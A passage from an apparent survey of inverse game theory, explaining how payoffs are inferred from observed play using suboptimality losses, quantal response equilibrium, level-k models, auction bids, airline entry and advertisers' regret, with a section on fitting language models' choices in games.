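The two power companies from earlier pay 30 euros per unit and face a price of 120 minus their total output. Each company's marginal profit is 90 minus twice its own output minus the other's, which is zero when both produce 30. If neither company can produce more than 25, both produce 25 and their marginal profit is 15. The inequality still holds because they can only reduce output. An analyst who assumed that marginal profit must be zero would infer a cost of 45 instead of 30.

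The inverse problem is to find a function f under which every observation satisfies the inequality with as small an error as possible. Duality replaces the infinitely many alternatives with a few constraints. If f is linear in the unknown parameters and the feasible sets have flat sides, the problem is a linear program.

An analyst who doesn't know the formula for f can search a very large family of functions, but infinitely many of them may fit the observations perfectly. Bertsimas and colleagues choose the smoothest of these, as measured by its norm, which is larger for functions that are steep or wiggly. The chosen function is a weighted sum of simple functions, one centred on each observation, so the computer has to find only finitely many numbers.

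They simulated 250 equilibria of a price game to show what this rule can miss. When they gave the method the correct formula, it recovered the companies' marginal revenue exactly. Without the formula, the smoothest function also explained all 250 observations exactly, but it was not the true marginal revenue function. The two functions agreed on the price at which marginal revenue is zero, because the equilibria reveal that price but barely constrain the curve elsewhere.

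### Counting what players could gain

A variational inequality measures errors by extending the slope of the payoff in a straight line, which exaggerates small mistakes. Suppose the first power company produces 33 units instead of 30, the second still produces 30, and there is no capacity limit. The first company could gain 9 euros by changing its output, and the second could gain 2.25. The suboptimality loss used by Feik and colleagues is the sum of these gains, 11.25. The slope of the first company's payoff at 33 is −6, so the straight-line estimate of its gain from stopping production is 6 × 33 = 198. The same estimate for the second company is 90, which brings the total to 288.

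When data are noisy, a method that minimises the larger measure can reduce it by choosing payoffs that are too flat. Feik and colleagues simulated 20 companies selling in seven markets and trained both methods on 20 observations from each of 50 random games. Without noise, both predicted new equilibria almost perfectly. Once the noise exceeded about 5% of the size of the equilibrium, the variational method's predictions became much worse, while the suboptimality method's worsened slowly. At high noise, extra data made the variational method worse but improved the suboptimality method.

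The suboptimality loss is convex when payoffs are linear in the unknown weights, and computing it requires only each player's best response. A small loss also guarantees a small prediction error if each player's own choice affects the payoffs strongly enough relative to the others' choices. The simulated companies meet this condition because their costs rise with output, but the two power companies don't. The advantage disappears in games with a payoff table, such as the penalty kick, because a player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, which makes the two measures equal.

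### A contest between payoffs and deviations

The same sum of gains can be the score in a zero-sum game. In the formulation of Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, one player picks the parameters θ to make the score small, and the other picks a deviation y_i for each real player to make it large:

min over θ of max over y of Σ_i [u_i(y_i, x_−i; θ) − u_i(x; θ)].

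Here x is the observed equilibrium, x_−i is the actions in x of the players other than i, and u_i is player i's payoff. Goktas and colleagues prove that the solutions to this problem are exactly the parameters that rationalise x. If each payoff is concave in the player's own action and each possible gain is convex in θ, simple gradient steps reach an error of ε in about 1/ε² rounds.

The method needs a way to look up the payoffs, and their slopes, for any strategies and parameters. In games that unfold over time, a simulator may supply only random samples of the payoffs. The running time is still provably polynomial under stronger assumptions, but the bound grows as 1/ε¹⁰. If the analyst sees only samples of play and not the strategies, the method must also find an equilibrium, and it is guaranteed to reach only a local solution.

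This formulation has no rule for choosing among parameters that fit equally well. The algorithm returns the average of the parameters it visited, so when many fit, its answer can depend on where it started. Goktas and colleagues simulated markets in which buyers with fixed budgets buy goods from sellers, and tested how often the algorithm found the true parameters in 500 markets of each type.

| Unknown | Buyers want the best value | Buyers want fixed proportions | Buyers spend fixed shares |
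|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets | 100% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Budgets and tastes | 12% | 1% | 99.6% |

Buyers who spend a fixed share of their budget on each good reveal their tastes directly, while those who buy only the best value reveal just that the other goods were worse value. In markets with best-value buyers whose tastes were unknown, the method found the true parameters only 12% of the time. The payoffs it recovered still explained the play almost perfectly, with an average total gain from deviating of 0.012.

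### The same play, different forecasts

In the toll example, the smallest-norm rule gives a different answer from the incenter. It fixes the total cost of the two observed trips at 1, as Bertsimas and colleagues' method does, and chooses the weights with the smallest sum of squares. The result is 60 cents a minute, at the edge of the range. Both values fit the observed play, but they give different forecasts of how many drivers would use the highway when the toll changes, as the table shows.

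| New toll | Incenter (44 cents) | Smallest norm (60 cents) | Any value that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| €5 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| €8 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The two rules give different predictions at €5 and the same prediction at €8. But the highway would be empty at €8 if a minute were worth 35 cents, which fits the old play just as well. Agreement between two rules is therefore weak evidence that their prediction is right.

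Even without a change, the smallest-norm answer doesn't give a single prediction. At exactly 60 cents driver 2 is indifferent, so it is also an equilibrium for both drivers to use the highway. Bertsimas and colleagues had a similar problem in a noisier price game, where their smoothest function had several equilibria.

Apart from such ties, the choice of rule is usually harmless if the analyst only wants to predict play under the same conditions, or under changes like those already in the data. Suppose that company 1 always charges 10 + s/2 and company 2 charges 10 + s, where s is an economic indicator, and production costs nothing. Company 1's sales might be 20 + s minus its price, so that its rival's price doesn't matter. Or they might be 10 plus its rival's price minus its own. Under either formula, company 1's best price is 10 + s/2 and its sales are the same, so the analyst can use either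 one to predict next year's price correctly, whatever s is.

Suppose that s is 10, so the companies charge 15 and 20, and a regulator caps company 2's price at 12. Under the first formula company 1 still charges 15, and under the second it cuts its price to 11. The cap breaks the link between company 2's price and the indicator, so past data can't show which forecast is right. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that their fitted function will explain new observations about as well as old ones, but only if the new observations come from the same source. They present the function as a tool for prediction and don't claim that it describes how the system works.

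They also argue for reporting the range of functions that fit, which they call an ambiguity set. A linear program finds the lowest and highest value that any such function takes at a given point. They advise caution in interpreting the fitted function if the alternatives behave very differently. They still regard the smoothest function as a reasonable single choice, because their guarantees for new data favour it.

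The range is often more useful for making a decision than a single answer chosen from it. A highway operator who trusted the incenter would raise the toll to €8.80, and one who trusted the smallest-norm answer would raise it to almost €12. If a minute is actually worth 35 cents, both would lose all their drivers and revenue. No toll guarantees more than the €6 the operator already collects across the whole range.

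The range also depends on the assumption that both drivers value time equally. Without it, we can infer from their play only that a minute is worth at least 30 cents to driver 1 and at most 60 cents to driver 2, so even a toll of €2 might not bring driver 2 onto the highway.

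## Inferring payoffs when players make mistakes

If players make a mistake less often when it would lower their payoff more, their mistakes are evidence about their payoffs. Most of the methods so far instead treat departures from equilibrium as errors to keep small.

### Equilibrium with errors

In laboratory games with mixed equilibria, subjects' average play is often close to the equilibrium frequencies, although individuals depart from them. When the payoffs are lopsided, even the average can be far from equilibrium. In the game below, Row wants to match Column (top with left, bottom with right) and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's payoff comes first.

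| | Column: left | Column: right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row's equilibrium mix depends only on Column's payoffs, so the prize of 8 shouldn't affect it, and Row should play top 50% of the time. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran a game with these payoff ratios in 2001. Foster (2026) reports in *Do Language Models Mix?* that 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose top.

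McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, had already proposed a model in which a player's own payoffs matter in this way. In its usual version, called logit, a player chooses action j with probability

P(j) = exp(λu_j) / Σ_k exp(λu_k),

where u_j is the expected payoff of action j given what the others do. A logit quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a set of strategies in which every player follows this rule and responds to the others' actual probabilities. The number λ measures the players' precision. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and as λ grows without limit the equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

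In the penalty kick with λ = 10, the kicker goes left 42% of the time and the keeper dives left 39% of the time, instead of 50% and 33%. The kicker favours the stronger side because the keeper doesn't guard it quite often enough to make both shots equally good.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted λ to several experiments by finding the value that made the observed choices most probable. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) lists later successes in auctions, bargaining and coordination games where Nash equilibrium had failed. The Coast Guard's PROTECT program uses the same choice rule to model attackers.

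### What a mistake reveals

Dividing the probabilities of two actions and taking the logarithm gives

ln(P(j)/P(k)) = λ(u_j − u_k).

If a player chooses one action 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, then λ times the payoff difference is ln 19, or about 2.94. With λ = 10, the difference is 0.294. In an exact equilibrium, the difference would be zero for both a 95-to-5 split and an even split. If the player always chose the first action, we could infer only that the second is no better.

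The logit rule also removes the sudden jump that made exact equilibria hard to learn from. An action that a player uses once in a thousand times is worse by 6.9/λ, and one used once in a million times is worse by 13.8/λ.

The precision of a payoff estimate depends on how often the player makes mistakes. Suppose the player has two actions, λ is known, and the analyst observes 1,000 choices. If the player picks the worse action 8% of the time, the standard error of the estimated payoff difference is about 5% of the difference, which is close to the lowest possible. The standard error is about 15% if the player picks the worse action once in a thousand choices, and more than 60% if the player chooses almost at random.

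Even so, noise doesn't supply enough equations to determine a whole payoff table. In a zero-sum game where each player has ten actions, the two players' action frequencies give 18 equations for 100 payoffs. The analyst still needs several related games, or a formula that derives the payoffs from a few unknowns.

### Precision and stakes

Only the product of λ and the payoffs appears in the logit rule. Doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell a careful player in a low-stakes game from a careless one in a high-stakes game. For this reason, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), which fits λ to the play of language models, also reports λ multiplied by the average range of payoffs the model faced.

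The ambiguity doesn't matter if the analyst only wants to predict play at the same λ in games whose payoffs combine the same unknowns. It does matter when something changes by a known amount. After the injury that lowers one of the kicker's scoring probabilities by 0.2, the share of shots to the right rises from 58% to 62% if λ = 10, but from 50% to 75% in exact equilibrium.

A known change in a payoff can also determine the scale. Suppose a driver takes the highway on 95% of days, and on 90% after the toll rises by €1, with no change in traffic. The log-odds fall from 2.94 to 2.20, so λ is 0.75 per euro, and the highway was worth €3.94 more than the back road before the increase. This assumes that the driver's precision stayed the same.

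### Differentiating through the equilibrium

A small change in payoffs can make a Nash equilibrium jump, but the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) of a zero-sum game is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs. *What Game Are We Playing?* (Ling, Fang and Kolter, 2018) uses this to fit payoffs by gradient descent.

1. Start with a guess at the payoffs and solve for the QRE.
2. Differentiate the equations that define it. This gives a system of linear equations for how every probability responds to each payoff.
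3. Adjust the payoffs in the direction that makes the observed actions more probable, and repeat.

In the kick game with λ = 10, if the chance of scoring with a shot to the right against a dive to the left falls by 0.01, the share of right shots rises by about a third of a percentage point. The solver can be part of a neural network that predicts payoffs from outside information, such as the weather in a poaching model. For games with hidden cards, Ling and colleagues use the sequence form.

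They fixed λ at 1, which means payoffs are measured in units of noise. In one simulation, the payoffs of a rock-paper-scissors game depended on two observable features. Going from 2,000 to 5,000 observations made the predicted strategies noticeably more accurate, but not the estimated payoffs. In another simulation, they used players' bets to estimate how likely the players thought each card was in a stacked four-card deck. *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019) made the solvers several orders of magnitude faster and allowed more general patterns of error.

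General-sum games can have several QREs. With λ = 5, the stag hunt has one in which the hunters choose the stag 1% of the time and another in which they nearly always do. Yu, Salfity and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give a condition on the payoffs of many-player games that guarantees a single QRE, and differentiate through it in much the same way. The condition is demanding because, unless players also bear costs that depend on their own mix, it requires each player's gain from another to equal the other's loss exactly. Yu and colleagues use the method to design games, choosing tolls and subsidies that lead players to avoid collisions or share resources fairly, so they don't need to find the true game.

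### Followers who err

Mistakes are especially useful in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. A follower who always best-responds reveals only which action is best, and learning the payoffs takes exponentially many rounds in the worst case. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, prove that if the follower errs according to the logit rule with a known λ, its mixed responses to as many leader strategies as the leader has actions determine its payoffs, except for amounts that don't depend on its choice.

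If the leader sees only the follower's individual actions, the number of observations needed grows with m log(mn)/(ρε²), where m and n are the numbers of leader and follower actions, ε is the accuracy and ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower uses any action. In simulations, learning was slower when λ was small, and became unreliable when λ was so large that the follower almost never made mistakes.

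Wu and colleagues also give an example in which ignoring mistakes is dangerous. The follower earns 1 from a good action and 0.9 from a bad one, whatever the leader does.

| | Follower errs | Follower plays well |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's first action | 100 | 0.9 |
| Leader's second action | −99 | 1.1 |

The entries are the leader's payoffs. A leader who expects perfect play chooses the second action to earn 1.1. Wu and colleagues cite human experiments that estimated λ at 7.6 for payoffs between 0 and 1. A follower with that precision makes the mistake 32% of the time, so on average the leader loses 31 with the second action and earns 32 with the first.

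### Estimating payoffs and precision together

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, turn the log-odds identity into a system of linear equations for the payoffs of a zero-sum game, assuming that the analyst knows λ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, drop that assumption. They describe each payoff as a weighted sum of known features and estimate λ times the weights by least squares. To separate λ from the weights, they assume that the squares of the weights sum to 1.

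The experiment used random games with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations. The true λ was 0.5. The error below is the distance between the estimated and true weights, averaged over 50 trials.

| Treatment of λ | Error |
|---|---|
| Estimated with the weights | 0.124 |
| Set to the true value, 0.5 | 0.140 |
| Set to 1 | 0.503 |
| Set to 0.25 | 1.045 |

The last two errors are mostly a matter of scale, because assuming twice the true precision halves every weight and assuming half of it doubles them. The joint estimate did slightly better than the one with the true λ because it used the true length of the weights, which nobody knows in a real application. When Virk and colleagues gave the method the wrong length, it still recovered the relative weights but got the scale wrong. So the data determine how much players care about one thing relative to another, and the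 normalisation sets the scale.

### When the model of error is wrong

All these estimates assume that errors follow the logit rule. Haile and colleagues prove that, without such a restriction, a QRE can explain any frequencies in any single game, as long as players use every action. Suppose that shooting right is better by 0.1, and that the kicker overrates the left by 0.15 on 95% of kicks and underrates it by 2.85 on the other 5%. The errors average zero, but the kicker shoots left 95% of the time, so an analyst who assumed logit errors would wrongly conclude that left was better.

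Less contrived errors also distort the inferred payoffs. Suppose a kicker can shoot left, high right or low right and finds all three equally good. The kicker first chooses left or right with equal probability, then, if right, chooses high or low with equal probability. The left shot is therefore chosen 50% of the time and each right shot 25%. The logit rule treats these as three unrelated actions, so it implies that the left shot has a higher payoff than either of the others, by ln 2/λ, or 0.07 if λ = 10.

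Assuming that players make no mistakes can be worse. In Goeree and Holt's game, Row played top 96% of the time. An analyst who treated this as an exact mixed equilibrium would conclude that Column gains 24 times as much from avoiding a match when Row plays bottom as when Row plays top, but the true gains are equal.

Logit QRE doesn't fully explain this game either. If both players have the same λ, no logit QRE has Row playing top more than about 85% of the time. Researchers have fitted similar games by giving each player a separate λ, or by adding risk aversion, which changes the payoffs. Most studies estimate a new λ for each version of a game. Haile and colleagues report that one distribution of errors explained how play changed across versions of the traveller's dilemma, but that a formal test on auctions rejected a fixed distribution. If λ changes with the rules, predicting play under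 new rules also requires predicting λ.

### Players who think a few steps ahead

Level-k models attribute departures from equilibrium to wrong beliefs about the other players. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy models, players instead respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.

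A level-1 Row expects Column to choose at random, so top is worth 4.5 and bottom 1.5. A level-2 Column expects Row to play top, so Column plays right. Level-k reasoning therefore explains Row's preference for top without assuming equilibrium or payoff errors.

The choice of model can greatly change the inferred payoffs. Suppose Row plays top 96% of the time, Column plays left 10% of the time, and an analyst knows every payoff except Row's largest prize. With logit errors and λ = 2, the analyst would infer a prize of 26 by assuming that Row responds to Column's actual play, but about 5 by assuming that Row is a level-1 player.

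Several kinds of data can separate the models:

- **Known payoffs.** In a logit QRE, players choose the better of two actions more often, given how the others actually play. Level-k players can mostly choose the worse one because they misjudge their opponents.
- **A change in one payoff.** An error-free level-1 Row always plays top if the largest prize is above 2, so raising it from 4 to 8 has no effect. Logit choices change gradually.
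- **Games that separate the levels.** In the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20, receives it, and gets 20 more for asking for exactly one less than the other player. If level 0 asks for 20, level 1 asks for 19 and level 2 for 18. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of this game, and shows a language model 30 past choices by an opponent of a known level.
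- **The order of play.** *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* fits players who make logit responses to the opponent's last action. Their successive choices depend on each other, whereas players who repeat a QRE choose independently each round.

### Fitting the play of language models

A language model scores every possible next word, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks words with lower scores. This resembles the logit rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the difference between two options' scores directly as a difference in utility. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) fitted λ to a model's choices in 400 decision scenarios and found 8.93 at temperature 1 and 13.25 at temperature 0.5. If the scores were proportional to payoffs and temperature were the only source of noise, halving the temperature would have doubled λ.

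Foster's experiment is a harder test because it compares choices in a game with known payoffs. Six models played both roles of Goeree and Holt's game, with a largest prize of 2, 4 or 8 times a base amount. When they reasoned before answering, they chose top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies at the highest prize. As Column, Gemini 3.8 Flash almost always went right. When Column goes right, bottom pays Row twice as much as top, so no logit QRE between copies of this model could produce its choices, even with a separate λ for each role.

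Payoff errors don't explain the other results well either. Raising all the prizes tenfold changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points, although with a fixed λ and the same opponent it should have multiplied the log-odds by ten. When the largest prize was only twice the base amount, top and bottom were equally attractive, and in all 1,440 replies Gemma 4 as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first.

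These choices look like level-k reasoning, and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that language models stay at one level throughout a game. But the written reasoning that Foster sampled from three of the models suggests a different explanation. In all 16 replies from Gemma 4, all 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 20 from Claude Haiku 5.5 as Column, the model worked out the equilibrium mix and then chose a single action. Columns that went right often did so because right had the larger equilibrium probability.

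Foster also asked the models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, with no opponent and no prizes. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the likelier letter in every reply after reasoning. Applied to these choices, the log-odds identity would imply an infinitely strong preference, although the task had no payoffs. Access to a random-number generator cut the models' average error from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. In the game, the generator brought Haiku and GPT-6 Luna close to equilibrium, but Gemma 4 rarely used it at the higher prizes. An analyst who fitted logit payoffs to Haiku's choices would therefore infer different games with and without the generator.

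*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for more kinds of error. It estimates the weight a model gives to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, inequality and the environment, together with five features of its decision-making: its precision, how much it discounts the future, how often it looks only one step ahead, its tendency to repeat itself, and its rate of random lapses. The absolute values of the weights must sum to 1, so their scale can't be confused with precision. The prompt discloses the rule the partner follows, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what the model believes about its partner.

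Abels and colleagues tested three models on three games about shared resources and public goods, with 500 scenarios per game. They predicted unseen choices better when they allowed for errors than when they assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game also had some predictive value in the others. Preferences they estimated from ten established choice tests and five of their own did not consistently predict play in the games. A low contribution can still reflect either selfishness or short-sightedness, so they report a range of plausible weights instead of a single estimate.

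## Inferring payoffs from auctions, markets and road traffic

Economists and engineers who infer payoffs from field data narrow the set of possible payoffs by making assumptions about what the players know and how they choose. The most demanding test of those assumptions is to forecast play under new rules, but few studies have had a rule change that allowed this test.

### From bids to values

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A bidder who wins by bidding their full value gains nothing, so everyone bids less than their value, and the analyst has to work out how much less.

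Let G(b) be the share of bids below b, and g(b) the share of bids per euro close to b. Someone who values the item at v and bids b against N − 1 rivals expects to earn

(v − b) × G(b)^(N−1).

A slightly higher bid wins more often but costs more when it wins. At the best bid the two effects cancel, so the derivative is zero:

(v − b) × (N − 1) × G(b)^(N−2) × g(b) = G(b)^(N−1).

Solving for v gives

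v = b + G(b)/((N − 1) × g(b)).

Suppose one of two bidders bids €30. If 60% of bids are below €30 and 2% fall in each one-euro interval around it, the bidder's value is 30 + 0.6/0.02 = €60. This matches the equilibrium of the earlier auction, in which values lay between 0 and 100 and everyone bid half their value. With three bidders and the same bids, the value would be €45, because people bid closer to their value when they face more rivals.

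Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, proved that the bids and the number of bidders determine the whole distribution of values, whatever its shape. Each bidder has only one unknown, their value, and each bid supplies one equation for it, whereas most inverse problems leave a large set of possible payoffs. The analyst also never has to solve for the equilibrium. As Athey and Haile (2006) point out in *Empirical Models of Auctions*, the analyst only needs to treat each bidder as a single decision-maker facing a distribution of rival bids that the analyst can observe.

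The formula assumes that bidders know their own values, that these values are independent, that bidders know the distribution of rival bids, and that they maximise their average profit. Some markets violate these assumptions. Oil companies bidding for a drilling lease don't fully know its value, and each would revise its estimate if it knew what the others had learned about the oil. Builders who win a road contract have less capacity for the next one, and Mireia Jofre-Bonet and Martin Pesendorfer attributed about half of the gap between bids and costs in highway auctions to this effect.

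Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tested the formula on a laboratory auction in which the experimenters had drawn the students' values at random between $0 and $30. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of one's value, but the students bid about 80%. From a bid of $24 by a student with a value of $30, the formula infers a value of 1.5 × 24 = $36, and the estimates did include many values above $30. With six bidders, the students were closer to equilibrium, and a statistical test did not detect a difference between the estimated distribution and the true one. Estimating a separate distribution of bids for each student fixed the problem with three bidders, though Bajari and Hortacsu have no firm explanation of why the students differed.

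Of the models tried, the logit quantal response model did worst. A student with a low value almost never beats five rivals, so all low bids earn about nothing. The logit rule therefore predicts that these students' bids will be scattered, but they were close to the students' values.

US timber sales, some of which use sealed bids and some open ascending bids, provide the nearest thing to a test of whether estimated values can predict bidding under new rules. Susan Athey, Jonathan Levin and Enrique Seira estimated values from the sealed-bid sales and used them to predict competitive bidding in the ascending ones. In several national forests, the actual bidding was less aggressive than predicted. Collusion could explain the difference, since it is easier when bidders can watch each other, but so could errors in the estimated values.

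Ascending auctions need a different method because people may stop bidding well below their limit or never bid at all. Philip Haile and Elie Tamer assumed only that nobody bids above their value and nobody lets a rival win at a price they would willingly beat. If bids must rise by at least €5 and a bidder stops at €55 on an item that sells for €70, that bidder's value is between €55 and €75. Even with such loose bounds, they concluded that reserve prices in timber auctions were probably too low, but that raising them would add little revenue.

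### Which airlines fly a route

Airlines' profits on a route are harder to infer because a game between airlines can have several equilibria. Suppose two airlines are each deciding whether to fly a route, and each is either strong (it makes money even against a rival), middling (it makes money only if it is alone) or weak (it never makes money). Both airlines know both types, but the analyst sees only who flies. The table shows who flies in equilibrium if neither airline randomises.

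| | Airline 2 strong | Airline 2 middling | Airline 2 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 strong | both | only 1 | only 1 |
| Airline 1 middling | only 2 | only 1 or only 2 | only 1 |
| Airline 1 weak | only 2 | only 2 | neither |

When both are middling, either airline can have the route to itself, and the theory doesn't determine which. Now suppose that both airlines fly 9% of routes, neither flies 4%, only airline 1 flies 50% and only airline 2 flies 37%. If the two airlines' types are independent, both of these accounts fit the data exactly:

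| | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Airline 1 strong, middling, weak | 30%, 50%, 20% | 36%, 48%, 16% |
| Airline 2 strong, middling, weak | 30%, 50%, 20% | 25%, 50%, 25% |
| Share of contested routes that go to airline 1 | 76% | 46% |

In account A the airlines are equally profitable, and airline 1 gets most of the contested routes for some other reason, such as having arrived first. In account B airline 1 is the stronger company. If airline 1 went bankrupt, airline 2 would fly 80% of the routes under A and 75% under B.

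Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, calls a model like this incomplete because it doesn't assign a single probability to each outcome. Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss had avoided the problem in 1990 by predicting only the number of firms. In the example, exactly one airline flies 87% of the routes, no matter which one gets the contested routes. But their approach fails when firms differ enough, since a market may have room for either one large airline or two small ones.

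*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) makes no assumption about which equilibrium occurs when there are several. For any candidate payoffs, a computer draws the unobserved part of each airline's profit many times and checks which combinations of airlines are equilibria. The share of draws in which a combination is the only equilibrium is a lower bound on its probability, and the share in which it is one of the equilibria is an upper bound. The estimate is the set of payoffs for which the observed frequencies lie between these bounds.

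Some routes narrow the set of payoffs consistent with the data. If airline 1's hubs are so far from a route that it would never fly there, airline 2's choice depends only on its own profit. Ciliberto and Tamer therefore used the detour through an airline's nearest hub as a cost that affects that airline's profit but not its rivals'.

Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to 2,742 pairs of US airports in the second quarter of 2001. The players were American, Delta, United and Southwest, plus one group of medium-sized airlines and one of small low-cost carriers. They assumed that the airlines knew each other's profits, that routes were in equilibrium, and that profits had a simple linear form. In one version, American's presence lowers a rival's profit by 8.8 to 10.9, and the low-cost carriers' presence lowers it by 14.6 to 19.6, on a scale where only relative sizes matter. These ranges reflect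 both sampling error and the ambiguity from multiple equilibria. In the same version, the number of airlines differed between equilibria in 52% of markets, so a method that assumes a unique number would have been wrong about half of the time. The actual combination of airlines was among the predicted equilibria in only a third of markets.

Ciliberto and Tamer then forecast the effect of repealing the Wright Amendment of 1979, which barred most flights between Love Field, an airport in Dallas, and places outside Texas and a few other states. In their simulation of 93 routes, repeal cut the share of routes with no airline by 64%, and by at least 62% for all the payoffs in the set. Congress partly repealed the law in 2006, and Southwest soon began one-stop or connecting flights from Love Field to 43 cities beyond the old limits. This agrees with the direction of the forecast but is little evidence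 of its size, since nonstop flights beyond those limits were to stay illegal until 2014. Ciliberto and Tamer worried that the method might overstate the effect, and called the forecast short-run because it holds the rest of each airline's network fixed.

A later model by Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer adds the prices that airlines charge once they enter a market. They presented it to the US Federal Trade Commission (*Mkt Structure and Competition*, 2016). They used it to simulate a merger between American and US Airways, and published it in 2021 as *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets*.

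### Assuming less about what firms know

Equilibrium requires each airline to predict correctly what the other will do. In 2008, Andres Aradillas-Lopez and Elie Tamer studied what can be inferred about payoffs if players are rational and know that their rivals are, but may still guess wrong. On a contested route, both airlines might then fly, each expecting the other to stay away, or both might stay away. In account A, the share of routes that both airlines fly could be anything from 9% to 34% instead of exactly 9%. Without assuming equilibrium, many more payoffs fit the same data.

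Other researchers still assume that players are in equilibrium, but not that the analyst knows what information the players had. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris used the mediator of a correlated equilibrium to represent any extra information players might have about each other, which keeps the equilibrium conditions linear. Vasilis Syrgkanis, Tamer and Juba Ziani applied this to auctions in 2017, including auctions of offshore oil leases. A linear program checks whether a given distribution of values could have produced the observed bids under some pattern of information.

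Lorenzo Magnolfi and Camilla Roncoroni did the same for entry games in 2023, assuming only that firms know their own payoffs and the distribution of their rivals' payoffs. They applied the method to Italian supermarkets to estimate how large malls affect local grocery stores. Their estimates and forecasts differed from those that assume complete information.

### Advertisers who are still learning

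Search engines run an auction every time someone searches, and advertisers can change their bids several times an hour. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, argue that equilibrium is implausible in such a market and assume only that advertisers have low regret over time.

Advertisers in these auctions bid an amount per click, and each pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. If a click is worth v to an advertiser, its payoff is v times its clicks minus its total cost. Let ΔP be the extra clicks it would have got from always making some fixed bid, and ΔC the extra cost. The advertiser's regret is at most ε if, for every fixed bid,

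v × ΔP ≤ ΔC + ε.

The analyst can compute ΔP and ΔC from the search engine's records by rerunning the old auctions with a different bid. This assumes that rivals would not have reacted and that the value of a click stays the same throughout.

Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks in a week for €60. A fixed lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for €38, and a fixed higher bid 125 clicks for €97.50.

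- The lower bid would have saved €22 and lost 20 clicks. Without regret, a click must be worth at least €1.10.
- The higher bid would have cost €37.50 more and brought 25 more clicks, so a click must be worth at most €1.50.

If we allow a regret of €5, the range widens to between €0.85 and €1.70. The set of pairs (v, ε) that satisfy all the inequalities is convex, and a computer can find the range of v for each ε by checking every possible bid.

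Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have brought 80 clicks for only €26, a click would have to be worth both at least €1.70 and at most €1.50. The smallest regret that any value allows is €2.22, at €1.59 per click. Nekipelov and colleagues use a similar rule to choose one value per advertisement, taking the value with the smallest regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned.

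They studied nine advertisers' accounts on Microsoft's Bing for one week. The accounts were from the same industry and changed their bids very often. About 30% of the advertisements in an account had almost no regret. For the others, the smallest relative regret was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Advertisers bid on average about 60% of their estimated value. Bids tended to be slightly lower relative to value for advertisements with higher regret, possibly because the advertisers were still experimenting. But a relative regret of 30% means that the advertiser earned 30% less than the best fixed bid would have, even at the most favourable value. For such advertisements, both the assumption of low regret and the estimated value look doubtful.

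Nobody outside the companies knows what a click was worth to them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) therefore tested the method on 120 people in a simulated advertising auction, where the experimenters had assigned the values. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from equilibrium methods. People with high values minimised their regret, but people with low values bid too much, so the method overestimated their values.

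*Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning* (Noti and Syrgkanis, 2020) compared forecasts of advertisers' bids using real data from Bing. Methods that assume advertisers have low regret predicted bids better than methods that assume they always best-respond. Forecasts improved further when the model allowed advertisers to care about being visible as well as about profit. Forecasting is a better test than fitting past bids, but the study tested forecasts only in the existing market, not under a new auction design. *Advancing Ad Auction Realism* (2023) models advertisers' learning algorithms directly, so its method for inferring values doesn't depend on the auction's format.

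### Coca-Cola and Pepsi

Sometimes the observed players keep changing their actions without settling down. Maddux, Pagan and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games*, assume that each player changes its action only to improve its payoff. The players need not reach an equilibrium or choose the best possible response.

They used the advertising budgets of Coca-Cola and Pepsi from 1968 to 1986 to infer how effective each company thought advertising was. In the model they use for Coca-Cola, its share M of the two companies' sales changes in each period by

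k₁ × √(Coca-Cola's budget) × (1 − M) − k₂ × √(Pepsi's budget) × M,

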